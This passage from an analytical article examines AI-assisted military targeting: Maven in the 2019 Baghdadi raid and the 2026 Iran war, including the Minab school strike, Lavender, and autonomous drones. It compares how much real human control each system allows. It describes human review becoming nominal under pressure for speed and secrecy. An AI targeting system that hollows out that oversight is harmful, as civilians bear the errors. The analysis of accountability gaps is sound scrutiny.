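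In an older case, during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm workers driving home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) bases its account partly on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and notes that the US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software may have been right that a vehicle was there, but the detection did not show whether the people inside were fighters, and the commander had to judge that during the raid.

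### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an attack on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed at least 175 people, including scores of children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that at least one American missile had hit the school. By then, the US government had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings of its investigation. Central Command declined to say whether artificial intelligence had played a role.

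The school building had once been part of a military base. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed new public entrances and a sports field, according to The New York Times (2026). People briefed on the preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency had nonetheless given Central Command information that labeled the building a military target.

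Unnamed officials have blamed people for the deadly school strike in Iran, telling the Times that artificial intelligence was "unlikely" to be the cause, Gizmodo reports. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. A later Los Angeles Times account, which The Decoder summarises, identified two main failures. Others missed a note from an intelligence analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and the military's systems did not share information with one another.

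If these accounts are right, a conscientious officer could have approved the strike even after a long review. Semafor observes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. More time would have helped only if they had used it to look for information they did not already have. Even if people were at fault, the software may also have contributed. It is not publicly known whether Maven handled this target or whether the pace of the first day discouraged anyone from requesting new images.

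The case also supports an argument for more software. A program that compared new images with old ones might have flagged the sports field, and a connected database might have displayed the analyst's note. But an army that uses such tools to add targets faster than it checks the old ones could make more mistakes of the same kind.

Central Command also had fewer people to look for such mistakes. Its team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, though a few returned during the Iran operations, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, a reprint of an investigation into the strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A reviewer may be able to refuse one target, but that does not stop a campaign whose target list has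 proved unreliable.

Commanders' demands are harder to document than the number of strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). These informed opinions do not show what any reviewer's superior demanded on a given day.

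### The five uses compared

"Alleged" marks claims that rest on anonymous sources and that the army concerned disputes.

| Use | Time per decision | Information on context | Knowledge of error rates | Ability to stop | Pace demanded by command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against missiles and drones | Seconds to about a minute and a half for many threats, by calculation; actual times unknown | Often good, at fixed sites without civilians | Unknown | Usually; not shot by shot in the fastest systems | Mostly set by the enemy; orders unknown |
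| Loitering munitions that select targets | None per target after launch | What the user knew at launch, plus any live video | Unknown | Varies with model and link; use in combat unknown | Unknown |
| Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone | Unknown | The camera picture until the link fails | Unknown | None once the link fails | Unknown |
| Lavender | Alleged: about 20 seconds; the IDF gives no figure | Surveillance data; some population figures apparently ten years old | Alleged: a sample showed about 10% errors | Officers could refuse; how often they did is unknown | Alleged: pressure for more targets |
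| Maven in Iran | Unknown | Many sources on one map; badly outdated for the Minab school, whose link to Maven is unknown | Older Pentagon figures exist; what users saw is unknown | People could refuse; how often they did is unknown | 13,000 targets in 38 days; orders to reviewers unknown |

The error-rate column has the fewest entries, and none comes from combat in Iran or Ukraine. The entries on stopping an attack show less human control than they appear to, because an officer may have the formal power to refuse an attack but lack the information to justify refusing.

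### Why so many cells are empty

Most of the gaps in what is known are due to secrecy. In February 2024 an official at Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such American statement about individual strikes. Maven had by then been in use there for about six years. The number of strikes it aided remains classified.

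Outsiders can work around this only roughly. Shabibi examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The article's title makes the stronger claim that harm increased. But the United States had loosened its strike rules there earlier that year, and without a list of the strikes that Maven aided, nobody can separate the two effects.

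News reports can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Much of the coverage of Lavender repeats what the same six officers said. For Maven, several outlets rely on one Washington Post report and describe it differently. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes its statement that Maven "suggested hundreds of targets", while Rudaw cites it for 1,000 targets that Maven reportedly helped to identify in the first day. Outlets can easily misreport a count of targets struck as a count of targets the machine chose. Anonymous officials who clear the software of blame may be protecting a programme they value, and anonymous officers who criticise it may be shifting blame from themselves.

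Armies could publish several of the missing details without revealing an intelligence source. Maven's users can validate a target and order a strike in the same program, so the software could record how long each review took and whether the user opened the underlying images. A high refusal rate alone would not prove careful review, since reviewers would also reject many targets if the software identified targets poorly. The military would therefore need to publish this rate with the typical review time and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers caught.
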